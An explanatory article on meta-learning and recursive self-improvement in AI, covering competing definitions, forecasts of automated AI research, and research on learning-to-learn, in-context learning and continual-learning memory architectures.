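# Meta-learning and self-improving AI: what it would take and why timelines are hard to predict

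## What meta-learning and recursive self-improvement mean

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. A machine-learning system learns its skills from data, but human engineers normally choose how it learns, including what it assumes before seeing any examples, how large a correction it makes after each mistake, and when it stops. Meta-learning automates some of these choices, and stronger versions of RSI also automate the engineers' job.

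For most of its history, RSI was a subject for speculation, but it is now also a company goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Informed forecasts of when such systems will arrive differ by years or decades, partly because people use the same words for different events, so the terms need careful definition.

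### Two loops and a coin

Take a learner whose whole job is to estimate how often a coin lands heads. It watches some tosses and then answers with

(heads + a) / (tosses + a + b)

where a and b are numbers that it holds before the first toss. They act like imaginary earlier tosses. A learner with a = b = 50 behaves as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails; a learner with a = b = 1 behaves as if it had seen one of each. Applying the formula to the tosses of one coin is the inner loop, the learning that happens within one task.

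The outer loop is the slower process that chooses a and b. Suppose it has long records of a thousand earlier coins. For each candidate pair, it runs the inner loop on the first ten tosses of every coin, squares the difference between each estimate and that coin's frequency of heads over the rest of its record, and averages the results. It keeps the pair with the smallest average. The best pair is a = b = 50 if the earlier coins' chances of heads cluster within about 0.05 of one half, and a = b = 1 if every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common.

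Now a new coin lands heads 8 times in 10. With a = b = 50, the estimate is 58/110, or 0.53. With a = b = 1, it is 9/12, or 0.75. Simple counting would give 0.8. If the new coin is from the honest mint, 0.53 is a much better estimate, and the learner reached it from only ten tosses. Meta-learning is attractive because experience with old tasks substitutes for data on the new one.

The same setting learns badly when the new coin is unlike the old ones. Suppose the coin really does land heads 90% of the time, and the tosses match that rate exactly:

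| Tosses seen | Estimate with a = b = 50 | Estimate with a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The learner with a = b = 50 needs 700 tosses to come within 0.05 of the truth, while the learner with a = b = 1 needs 14. The outer loop chose 50 correctly for the coins that people gave it, so another million coins from the honest mint would only confirm that choice.

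The outer loop was also very limited. People picked the formula, the error score and the list of candidate pairs, so it could change only two numbers, a and b. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, no choice of a and b would let the learner detect the pattern. In a neural network the outer loop may set millions of numbers, but the arrangement is the same.

### Where the two aims part

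In ordinary meta-learning, people design the outer loop, and it stays fixed while it runs. The method used to search over a and b is no better at the thousandth coin than at the first. In recursive self-improvement, what the outer loop produces also improves the outer loop.

The coin learner can never take that step, however good its estimates become, because being good at judging coins doesn't help it design search procedures. The step becomes possible only when the outer loop produces a system that is good at the outer loop's own work, such as writing training code, choosing experiments and judging results. A language model that writes software meets that condition at least in part.

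*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and separated "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. The coin search is bounded because it is judged by prediction error throughout. Nearly all the surveyed work is bounded too, and in most of it an automatic signal scores each change and a person audits the outcome. The survey is decent evidence about the open literature, though its sorting relied on keyword rules and a single annotator. It is weak evidence about company practice because it covers the big laboratories only through what they publish.

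### Origins

Discussions of RSI usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good that later writers mostly date to 1965. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no mechanism for it.

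Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich proposed applying genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, copies the more successful ones with random changes, and repeats. In Schmidhuber's design, the programs that make the changes also evolve, as do the programs that change those programs. Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI in a set of slides. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) lists it as his first publication on meta-learning. Schmidhuber is describing his own work, but both labels seem fair, because meta-learning becomes RSI when the outer loop can evolve too.

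*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards, and perhaps with coining it. His "seed AI" was an AI designed to understand and modify itself. In a 2007 text quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), he expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only after such a system had reached significant general intelligence.

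Developers now talk about large numbers of AI agents doing the work of a research department, rather than one program editing itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduced the term "intelligence recursion" for a population of AIs collectively designing the next generation with full autonomy.

### What people now mean by RSI

Everyone agrees that RSI involves feedback in which models' abilities affect how models improve. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found little agreement beyond that. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. Others apply it only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term most narrowly, for an AI system that fully autonomously designs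 and develops its own successor.

By the loosest standard, RSI is already happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By Anthropic's standard, it has not happened; the company writes in its essay, "We are not there yet". *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines RSI broadly, as AI systems contributing to their own improvement, but reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

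A single person or company can also use the term in more than one sense. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes in his newsletter between a "maximalist" RSI, the autonomous kind, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. OpenAI describes its "progress toward RSI" as a matter of degree that can be tracked, and writes separately of "full RSI", which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. None of these usages settles how to interpret current practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use.

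Forecasting when AI research will become fully autonomous is an awkward way to predict how fast it will move. A laboratory in which AI does nearly all the work while people pick the problems would not meet Anthropic's definition, yet it might move several times faster than it does today. Anthropic itself argues that progress would compound even if its model Claude never acquired good research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and results are worth pursuing. An AI that built its successor without help would count as fully autonomous, but it would change very little if the successor were no better.

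### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, respond by avoiding RSI as a technical term. They define four narrower ones.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had one for a long time. R&D automatability means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers and at the same cost. A feedback loop can exist for years without automatability, because AI may help with only a few parts of the job. For example, OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents every day, but people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Automatability also differs from automation, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI is able to do.

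Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Good's argument overlooks the difference between this and automatability. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability) also doubles the amount of research done per month. If ideas become harder to find, so that each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, successive doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27. Progress slows even though AI does all the research. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, they take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. These figures are invented, but the central question in the dispute is whether the research needed for each doubling grows faster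 than the amount done per month. Cunningham and colleagues built their growth model to put real numbers on this comparison. Even in the second case, a scarce input that AI cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments, can slow progress.

Acceleration does not require full automation either. Under the definition, human labour only has to stop growing, so progress could in principle start to drive further progress while people still did part of the work.

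Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The series of 12, 9 and just under 7 months would in theory meet this definition, because infinitely many such doublings fit into 48 months. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this requires the generation time, which is the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, to rapidly approach zero. If building and testing a new model always takes at least three months, at most sixteen rounds fit into 48 months, and sixteen finite improvements cannot make capabilities infinite. Capabilities can still grow faster than any exponential, so self-sustaining acceleration does not imply an explosion.

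Many authors use "intelligence explosion" far more loosely than this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham quotes in his survey of definitions, describe a "software intelligence explosion" as several years of AI progress compressed into one through software advances alone. Ord's result leaves that possibility wide open, because evidence against infinite growth is almost no evidence about whether AI could make five years' progress in one.

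### Four places where the loop can stall

Researchers name four bottlenecks that affect both the meta-learner and the laboratory that wants to automate itself. Memory matters because improvements have to last to build on one another, and Chen and colleagues observe that the answers a model refines during use are lost when the episode ends. Data limits what an outer loop can prepare a learner for, as the honest mint did, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of high-quality data could hold capabilities back. Optimisation is hard because an outer loop can judge a change to the learning procedure only by running that procedure, which takes ten tosses per coin in the example and may take a whole training run for a large model. Engineering includes the code, hardware, experiments and checking that turn an idea into a trained model, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any one of these steps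 can constrain the entire loop.

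## How a network is trained to learn

The coin learner had two adjustable numbers, so its outer loop could try every candidate pair. A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. That is too many to try every combination, so training uses gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss, a measure of error, would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta-learning uses the same method, but its loss measures how well the network learns.

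### The objective

Take one task and split its examples into two parts. The inner loop learns from the first part, and the outer loop scores the result on the second. Written out, the outer loop chooses θ to minimise

average over tasks of loss( learn(θ, first part), second part )

Here θ stands for everything the outer loop may set, and "learn" is the inner loop. In the coin example, θ was the pair a and b, the first part was ten tosses, and the second part was the rest of the coin's record.

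The second part has to be new to the learner. If the outer loop had scored each estimate against the same ten tosses, it would have chosen a = b = 0, because simple counting reproduces their frequency exactly, and the learner would have gained nothing from a thousand earlier coins. The size of θ also matters, because two numbers can only capture what the coins have in common, but a large network could store the answers to every training task separately, which lowers the same average without any learning.

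### Learning where to start

MAML, the method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and learns only the weights from which it starts. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, start from θ and compute the gradient of the loss on a few examples.
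3. Take a step of size α to get weights adapted to that task: θ′ = θ − α × gradient.
4. Measure the loss of θ′ on new examples from the same task.
5. Move θ in the direction that lowers the sum of those losses.

Ordinary pretraining on many tasks finds weights that already do well on average, without accounting for adaptation. A network with a single weight w and two tasks shows the difference. Task A has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0. Task B has the loss 0.1 × (w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10 but slopes much more gently. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles near w = 0.9. From there, one gradient step of size 0.5 on task A brings its loss to zero, but a step of the same size on task B leaves a loss of 6.7. MAML settles at w = 10. The combined loss there is 100 before adaptation, compared with 9 for ordinary training, but one step on either task leaves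 that task with zero loss. The starting point doesn't need to be close to task A's answer, because one step reaches it from anywhere.

Finn and colleagues demonstrated the effect with sine waves. Each task was to reproduce a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. Ordinary pretraining on all the waves had given one network contradictory answers for the same input, and five points were too few to correct this. The network trained with MAML adapted well from five points. It could also infer half of a wave when all the points lay in the other half, so its starting weights had evidently captured the repeating shape.

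On MiniImagenet, a test with photographs, the network gets five categories it has never seen and one labelled picture of each. Guessing would score 20%. Conventional fine-tuning scored 28.9% and MAML 48.7%; with five pictures per category, the scores were 49.8% and 63.1%.

The last step of the procedure takes a lot of computation because the computer has to work out how the loss after learning depends on the weights before learning, which means taking the gradient of a gradient step. Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that ignores this dependence and applies the gradient at θ′ directly to θ. Accuracy with one picture per category barely changed, at 48.1%, and the network computation ran about a third faster. However, their inner loops were very short, and the outer loop's gradients can become unstable over long ones.

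### Letting the activations do the learning

MAML still learns by a method that people invented, whereas in black-box meta-learning, training produces the method too. The network learns a new task by changing its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes an input, instead of its weights. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell built such a learner from a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations called its hidden state from one input to the next. They trained the weights by gradient descent over many tasks, then kept them fixed while the network used its hidden state to learn a new task.

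*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied this design to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. For example, the agent might play a row of slot machines that each pay out with an unknown probability. After every pull, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward, updates its hidden state and picks the next machine. The hidden state carries over from pull to pull and resets when the agent starts a new row. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per row, so a pull that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if it reveals which machines to avoid. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also notes that the objective rewards quick exploration even though nobody programs the agent to explore.

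With five machines and ten pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 payouts per row across 1,000 new rows of machines. Choosing at random averaged 5.0, and the Gittins index, a strategy proven optimal for a closely related problem, averaged 6.6. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 439 payouts, fewer than the 464 for the Gittins index.

Duan and colleagues then looked for the cause of that gap. They trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins strategy, and it performed as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore implement a better learning algorithm than reinforcement learning had produced, so the gap came from the outer loop.

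### Memorising, recognising or learning

The slot machines that tested RL² came from the same distribution as those that trained it. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied when a black-box network learns a method that also works on quite different data. Earlier researchers had achieved such generality by building structure into the learner by hand, which takes effort and may rule out good algorithms. Kirsch and colleagues used a plain transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with very little built in. All four bottlenecks appear in this study. Data, memory and optimisation each limited the learner, and the plain design was meant to avoid the fourth, engineering.

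The researchers needed thousands of tasks, so they made them from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled every image by multiplying its pixels by the same random matrix, then shuffled the ten labels. All the scrambled threes might now be labelled 7, for example. Knowing what a three looks like doesn't help with a new task, so the network has to infer the labels from examples. It received up to 99 labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image. Training used the sum of its errors on these predictions, from the one made with no examples to the one made with 99.

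The outcome depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them and answered at once, so further examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, and its accuracy rose as it read them, but only on tasks from its training. Beyond a threshold that Kirsch and colleagues put at 8,192 tasks, accuracy also rose on new scrambles and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A transformer trained only on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing.

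The last change was abrupt. At around 6,000 tasks, runs that differed only in their random starts almost all ended as either memorisers or general learners. The threshold depended on the experiment. In another set-up, 16,384 tasks still produced memorisation. The transition was smoother with Fashion-MNIST, and small networks didn't generalise at all.

Kirsch and colleagues also compared several learners after 99 examples, where guessing would score 10%. They had tuned all the meta-learners on MNIST.

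| Learner | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from scratch | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| Plain transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| VSML, with hand-built weight sharing | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |

MAML did worse on digits than gradient descent with no meta-learning. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML works mainly by reusing features that its tasks share, which are less useful when the tasks are scrambled in so many ways. The hand-built learner still did best, so doing without engineering reduced performance.

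The recurrent network's poor results led Kirsch and colleagues to study memory. A black-box learner has to keep everything it has learned about the current task in its state, the information it can carry from earlier examples to the next prediction. An LSTM compresses this information into a hidden state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps separate records for every example at every layer, so its state grows with each example. Kirsch and colleagues varied the state size of several architectures and found that it predicted learning ability better than parameter count did. Architectures with equal state sizes learned about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights. This is good evidence for the small models they trained, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory, because LSTMs with a larger hidden state were also harder to train.

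Some runs neither memorised nor generalised. The loss hardly moved for long periods, around 35,000 training steps in one case, and then dropped sharply. During the plateau the network picked up small accidental regularities in its training tasks, and its loss on new tasks rose. Kirsch and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Larger batches of tasks shortened the plateau in training steps, although the network then saw more tasks in total before leaving it.
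- Adam, their optimiser, enlarges very small gradients, but a constant in its formula limited the effect. Reducing the constant more than halved the plateau.
- Keeping the labels in one fixed order for part of every batch removed the plateau entirely. The network memorised the easy order first and then went on to general learning.
- Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can bring on late generalisation in other settings, failed to turn memorisers into learners.

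Accuracy on photographs stayed low until the transformer received features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It then reached about 45% on CIFAR10 from 100 examples and could still learn the other datasets. But 100 examples is a tiny training set compared with the millions that conventional learning algorithms often process, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length.

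### A learning rule from DeepMind

People normally write the rule that turns a reinforcement learning agent's rewards into changes to its weights. In DQN, a rule from 2015, the agent predicts future reward and moves each prediction towards the reward it just received plus the predicted value of what comes next. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper, used the outer loop to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

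The successor project, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for an article in *Nature*, did this at a far larger scale. It uses a population of agents that each play their own game. Each agent chooses actions and also outputs numbers with no assigned meaning. A shared "meta-network" reads the agents' outputs and rewards and sets targets for both the actions and the extra numbers. The agents move towards these targets by gradient descent. The outer loop then works back through those updates and adjusts the meta-network so that the agents would have earned more reward. At the start the meta-network is random and its targets are not useful. By the end, the extra numbers carried information about coming events, including large rewards.

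Oh and colleagues trained the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both families to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. They report that the rules beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. Since new agents started from scratch in unfamiliar games, the rules transferred a way of learning rather than skills at particular games.

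People still chose the games, the agents' networks, what the meta-network reads, and gradient descent as the way to follow its targets. They also designed the outer loop and set how long each agent trained before a new one replaced it. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that this was between 20 million and 200 million steps, and that producing Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU cores running for 60 hours. The finished rule trains agents but doesn't help to discover the next rule. It is unclear whether working back through agents' updates is the best kind of outer loop. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared alternatives that include evolutionary search and language models that propose code, and noted a severe lack of such comparisons before theirs.

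Outside tests of Disco103 have given mixed results. Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared it with DQN on six small tasks. Disco103 did better on two, the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, but lost the other four, including Breakout, where it scored 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. The results are weak evidence about the published claims, because Gaspard's agents had small networks, read the console's memory instead of the screen and trained only briefly. They do suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered.

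In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) changed the conditions in another way, by pairing Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning. In short navigation runs, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent itself got slightly worse when tested with the version of its partner from before training. In runs eight times as long, it overtook MAPPO, a human-designed rule. Luo and Li call the regularities they found "laws", which seems too strong for results from a handful of simulated environments.

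As in the transformer experiments, varied tasks mattered for DiscoRL. Oh and colleagues found that its rule improved as its environments became more numerous, diverse and complex. But 103 environments were enough, whereas the plain transformer needed thousands of tasks. The most likely reason is that DiscoRL has much more built in. Its agents already learn by gradient descent and keep what they learn in their weights, so they don't have to fit it all into activations. Kirsch and colleagues' threshold and their finding about state size therefore seem to apply to black-box learners rather than to all forms of meta-learning.

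### Whether language models learn or recognise

A language model often does better on a task after reading a few worked examples in its input, although its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning, and developers did not have to train for it separately. The argument that pretraining is accidental meta-learning is based on a similarity between training objectives. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer was trained to minimise its error on each label given all the earlier examples, much as a language model is trained to minimise its error on each word given all the earlier words. If every document counts as a task, the two objectives have the same form. In a document that lists countries with their capitals, for example, a network predicts better if it detects the pattern in the first lines and uses it in the rest. On this view, pretraining is the outer loop, and the inner loop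 runs in the model's activations as it reads.

Kirsch and colleagues cite research that attributes in-context learning to statistical properties of text. They also hypothesise that language contains many easy sub-tasks that a network can memorise first, much like the fixed label order that removed the plateau in their experiment. This might explain why training on ordinary text is enough to produce in-context learning, but they did not test the hypothesis on language.

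It is harder to tell whether the model learns the task from the examples or only works out which familiar task they belong to, because performance improves with more examples in both cases. For example, a learner might be built to treat every coin as landing heads either 50% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely at first, and to use the tosses only to tell which. Its predictions improve quickly on those two kinds of coin. But if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, then after 70 heads in 100 tosses the learner assigns more than 99.9% probability to the 50% coin, and further tosses will raise that probability. The earlier learner with a = b = 1 would estimate the chance of heads as 0.70 from the same tosses.

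In this example, both learners apply the same rule of probability and differ only in the possibilities they consider beforehand. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link of this kind for meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many tasks gives the network a prior, meaning a set of expectations about what a new task may be. Recognition and learning are then two ends of a range, and a model could recognise common tasks such as translation and still learn an unusual one from scratch.

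A convincing test needs tasks that the model cannot have seen in training. Kirsch and colleagues could build such tasks because they controlled the training data, and their transformer learned new scrambles and new datasets. This is strong evidence that a transformer can run a general learning algorithm in its activations. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the same architecture also produced memorisers and recognisers, and nobody can easily say which tasks are absent from a large collection of text. Tests with invented rules and arbitrary labels avoid part of that difficulty, but they can be too easy. When Kirsch and colleagues tested learning arbitrary labels for ten random patterns, the plain transformer scored 100%, but so did gradient descent from scratch.

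## Memory and learning after training

A language model can learn from examples in its input, but that learning lasts only as long as its activations, which normally disappear when the session ends. The weights last, but developers usually freeze them before release, so the thousandth user gets the same model as the first. Continual learning means learning new things after initial training without losing old ones. How well it can work depends on where the new information is stored.

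### Four places to keep it

A recurrent network keeps what it learns in its hidden state. An LSTM with 512 units stores two numbers per unit, or 1,024 in total, however much text it has processed. Every new token (a word or piece of a word) changes those same numbers.

At every layer, a transformer's attention cache stores a key for each token, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. In a transformer with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, one token adds 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers to the cache. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache holds 16 billion numbers, which is 16 million times the size of the LSTM's state. At two bytes per number, it takes up 33 gigabytes. Such gaps help explain why Kirsch and colleagues found that state size predicted learning ability better than parameter count did.

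The weights are a third store. A transformer of this shape might have 70 billion of them, about as many numbers as its cache holds after 430,000 tokens. Pretraining compresses far more text than that into the weights, so they lose most of the exact wording.

The fourth kind of memory is external files. The same novel saved as plain text takes up about 400 kilobytes, roughly 1/80,000 the size of its cache. But the file holds only the words, so the model has to process them again each time it uses them.

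| Store | Cost to write | Cost to read | Cost to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | One small update per token | The same for every token | Tiny, but new material displaces old |
| Attention cache | Little beyond processing the token | Rises with the number of tokens already stored | 163,840 numbers per token, in fast and expensive memory |
| Weights | At least one gradient step, at most a new training run | Nothing extra, since every prediction uses them | Nothing extra for one shared model; a copy or add-on per user for personal learning |
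| External files | Writing a note or saving a transcript | A search, plus processing the text again | Very little |

### Why new learning damages old

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new material ruins a network's performance on old material. It occurs because the network uses the same weights for both. The network with one weight w from the discussion of MAML is a simple example. Training on task A, whose loss is w², brings w to 0. Task B's loss doesn't penalize worse performance on task A, so further training on task B alone moves w to 10 and raises the loss on task A from 0 to 100.

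One remedy is to add a penalty of λ × w² for moving away from task A's answer. With λ = 0.1, training settles at w = 5, where the loss is 25 on task A and 2.5 on task B. With λ = 0.9, it settles at w = 1, where the losses are 1 and 8.1. A strong penalty protects old learning (stability) but reduces the capacity to learn something new (plasticity). Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, sets a separate penalty for each weight according to how much that weight mattered for earlier tasks.

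Because real networks have many weights, some settings of those weights may suit both tasks. Training on old and new data together can find such settings, but it requires keeping the old data and processing it again. The attention cache avoids the conflict between tasks by adding records instead of changing them, so it keeps growing.

### Layers that train while they read

Test-time training continues gradient descent while the model is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) used it to move the content of a long text into the weights. The paper's transformer can attend only to about the last 8,000 tokens. It reads in blocks of about 1,000 tokens and, after each block, takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting that block. The step changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of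 the network. Each of these layers is paired with a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

As in MAML, the outer loop learns the starting weights. Here it optimizes them to lower the model's prediction errors as the model reads. Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a small model so that weight updates were its only memory. The updates barely helped when the model started from ordinary weights, but with meta-learned starting weights it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. However, the sequences were only 128 tokens long.

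At 3 billion parameters, the complete model predicted text better than a full-attention transformer at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed inputs of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster. The better predictions don't prove that it has better memory, because most of the advantage came from the early part of each text, and some appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights can specialise in the current passage if later updates will adapt them to the next one.

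Tests of how many layers to update provide better evidence of memory. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating six was.

What the updates store is not an exact record. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it:

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Short window, no updates | Short window with updates |
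|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The window covers half of a 16,000-token text, a quarter of a 32,000-token text, and so on, so the scores in the last column are about what one would expect if the model found the passkey only when it was still inside the window. The updates apparently retained information that helps predict ordinary prose but completely lost the passkey, which is an arbitrary string.

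Training also ran 3.4 times slower than for a full-attention transformer at 8,000 tokens, and developers do most pretraining at short lengths like this. The experiments tested memory only within a single text, so they don't show whether a model could carry a skill from one job to the next.

### Deciding what to store and for how long

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google Research, put the changing weights in a separate memory. This is a small neural network that learns to produce each token's value from its key. For each token, the update is

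change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

The gradient is large when the memory's prediction was badly wrong, so surprising tokens change the memory more. The term with η carries some of that surprise forward, because important details may come just after a surprising token. The term with α makes old content fade. The outer loop trains the network to set these three numbers as it reads.

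The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. The best averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size and 51.4% for the best earlier hybrid. In a test of finding a hidden word in 16,000 tokens, the best version scored 95.2%, while three earlier models with fixed-size memories scored zero. That comparison did not include a transformer with full attention. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens.

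*Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, confirmed that the memory recovers some of the information lost when a model processes text in chunks. But when the rest of the network was frozen, updating the memory was not enough for the model to learn meaningfully during use. This is consistent with the experiment without attention, in which weight updates helped little if the network had not trained with them. Such a memory probably won't work if developers attach it to a finished model without more training.

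In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from one memory to several that change at different speeds. They describe an ordinary transformer as a system with only two speeds, since its attention adapts to every token and its feed-forward weights never change after training. Their design uses a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at speeds between these two. One block might update every 500 tokens, another every few thousand, and a third even less often. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can help restore it. Their full architecture, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns to modify its own update rule.

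To test continual learning, the researchers converted two existing language models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to Hope and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of bank customer query. Hope beat elastic weight consolidation, ordinary in-context learning and a method with an external learner on all three datasets. In tests on long documents, models with more memory levels did better, and models whose slowest block updated more often did worse, presumably because their most persistent memory was less stable.

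Exact recall was still a weakness. These are percentage scores for Hope, for a variant that keeps full attention, and for an ordinary transformer, all on texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Item to retrieve | Transformer | Hope with full attention | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 78.2 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 24.8 |
| One key among several | 61.4 | 60.8 | 14.8 |
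| Answers to several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 24.8 | 11.4 |

Hope did better than earlier models with fixed-size memories on nearly all of these tests, but the plain transformer beat it on five of the six. The variant with full attention roughly matched the transformer, so the slow blocks seem to work best alongside a cache.

*Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's announcement by Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), says the aim is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The classification results are reasonable evidence that the method mitigates forgetting. They fall well short of showing that it can avoid forgetting completely, because the slow blocks also change eventually, and a few classification tasks are far less varied than years of use.

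### Training on self-written notes

In these designs, the model learns from text in the order and form in which it arrives. SEAL, a method from MIT that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, lets the model rewrite the material first. In the main experiment, the inner loop goes as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
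2. The computer fine-tunes the model on that list, using a small set of add-on weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the researchers generated five self-edits, tried all of them, and kept the one that led to the best answers. They then trained the model to produce text like the winners, and repeated the process once with a new batch. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

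| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach a model just by training it on documents. Training on the model's own notes helped a lot, even before the outer loop improved them. The outer loop accounted for about half of the total gain on single passages, but only 2.8 of the 11.1 points when the model learned 200 passages together.

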